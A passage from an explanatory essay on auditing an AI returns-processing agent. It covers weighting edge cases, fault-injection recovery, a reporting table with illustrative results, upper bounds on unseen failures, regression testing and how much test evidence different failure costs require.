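| 16% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Halving or doubling the share of edge cases changes the result more than moving from one end of the interval to the other. The developers would therefore learn more from keeping that share up to date than from testing another 50 edge cases. Updating it also takes less work, because they can sort returns into routine and unusual without running the agent or knowing the correct refunds. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share, since the agent would reach 99% only if fewer than about 1.3% of returns were edge cases.

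For a general assistant, the mix of tasks can matter even more. Zhao cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, that user would see a success rate of about 87%. A user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted each test by its number of questions, and they warn that such stand-ins aren't suitable for real deployments. Zhao points out that even usage records may contain few examples of important kinds of task, and that users give feedback selectively.

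Finally, the developers take 50 routine tasks that the agent has solved and rerun each one without a fault and with each of three faults. Suppose the agent pays 12 of the 50 customers twice when a refund goes through but its confirmation gets lost. The developers can't combine this result with the 94%, which assumes working tools, until they know how often confirmations get lost. If their payment logs show one lost confirmation per thousand returns, the shop should expect about 240 double refunds per million returns.

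### What to report

The developers can fit the whole audit into one table. The results are invented, but the rows would suit most agents.

| What to report | The returns agent |
|---|---|
| Task source | The agent wrote the 200 routine tasks. The 50 edge cases come from last year's returns. |
| Answer keys and checker | A clerk worked out every refund. A program checks the final database and counts the payments. |
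| Distinct tasks | 200 routine tasks and 50 edge cases |
| Runs per task | One for routine tasks, three for edge cases, one for each fault |
| Success by kind of task | Routine: 200 of 200. Edge cases: 39 of 150 runs, with 11 of 50 cases solved every time. |
| Estimated success in use | 94% if 8% of returns are edge cases, 88% if 16% are |
| Recovery by fault | No fault: 50 of 50. Timeout: 48 of 50. Lost confirmation: 38 of 50. Item missing from the order record: 21 of 50. |
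| Severity of failures | First run of the edge cases: 30 refunds off by less than €20, and 7 valid returns refused. Lost confirmations: 12 double refunds. |
| Upper bound where no failure was seen | Failures on routine returns: 1.5%. Deleted customer accounts: 1.8% of all returns. |

The last row keeps readers from taking "none seen" to mean "never happens". The agent deleted no accounts in 200 routine tasks and 50 edge cases, so the deletion rate could still be as high as 1.5% on routine returns and 5.8% on edge cases. Weighting these limits by each type's share of returns in use gives an overall limit of 1.8%, or 18,000 deleted accounts in a million returns.

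The number of runs is easy to get wrong in a report. Rabanser and colleagues describe running each task five times, but GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% on the 26 airline tasks doesn't match any number of successes in the 130 runs that would make. It matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task. The consistency score of 0.829 also fits three runs per task, with 21 tasks having the same result every time and 5 varying.

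*SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks, states plainly that its tasks aren't a representative sample of any organisation's work, that each agent attempted each task once, and that a language model helps to score 107 of the tasks. It also states that it has no figures on how well the model's scores agree with people's. This disclosure helps readers use the scores to compare agents on these tasks without mistaking them for success rates in an office.

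### Do routine tests still have a use?

Even after the audit, the original 200 tasks are still the best way to notice when an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose a new version of the model mishandles 2% of routine returns. The 200 tasks have a 98% chance of including at least one return that it mishandles, and because the old version passed every task, even a single failure is worth investigating.

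The edge cases are much less suitable for this, because the agent already fails about three quarters of them and has little room to get worse. The developers should run both sets after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automating this and raising an alert when a reliability metric changes by more than chance would explain.

A second objection is that stress tests make an agent used only for narrow work look worse than it is. This is right if unusual cases never reach the agent. Suppose the shop's website sends nine out of ten edge cases to a clerk, and everything else to the agent. Edge cases then make up 0.9% of the agent's work, and its success rate rises to 99.4%. Narrow use also makes some metrics irrelevant. An agent that gets requests from a form with fixed fields doesn't need to cope with different wordings. Rabanser and colleagues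 accept that users can leave out metrics that don't fit their purpose.

But a narrow job can still include unusual cases. The returns agent only handles returns, and 8% of them are edge cases. Developers who cite narrow use in an agent's favor need to show that something keeps such cases from reaching it, and the 50 edge cases are a good way to test whether the website's filter does.

### How much evidence is enough?

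A 94% success rate may be good enough. If a wrong refund costs the shop €30 on average, the 6% of failures cost an average of €1.80 per return, which may be less than paying a clerk to handle the return. When failures are cheap and easy to reverse, the developers can compare these average costs and stop testing once it is clear which is lower.

Expensive failures need more evidence. The rule of three gives the number of representative tasks that the agent has to pass without a failure:

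tasks needed ≈ 3 × cost of one failure / acceptable loss per task

If the shop can accept an average loss of 30 cents per return, the agent needs 300 clean tasks when a failure costs €30, and 30,000 when a failure deletes an account and costs €3,000 to put right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents often have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A low average loss is not enough reassurance about catastrophes. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a rate that nobody could confirm by testing an agent on sample tasks.

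Human review reduces the evidence needed. If a clerk must approve every refund and catches four out of five mistakes, a 6% failure rate drops to 1.2%. Rabanser and colleagues want the required reliability to rise with the agent's independence. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

Developers can also make the worst failures impossible. An agent that handles returns doesn't need to delete customer accounts, and removing its permission to do so takes much less work than running 30,000 tests.
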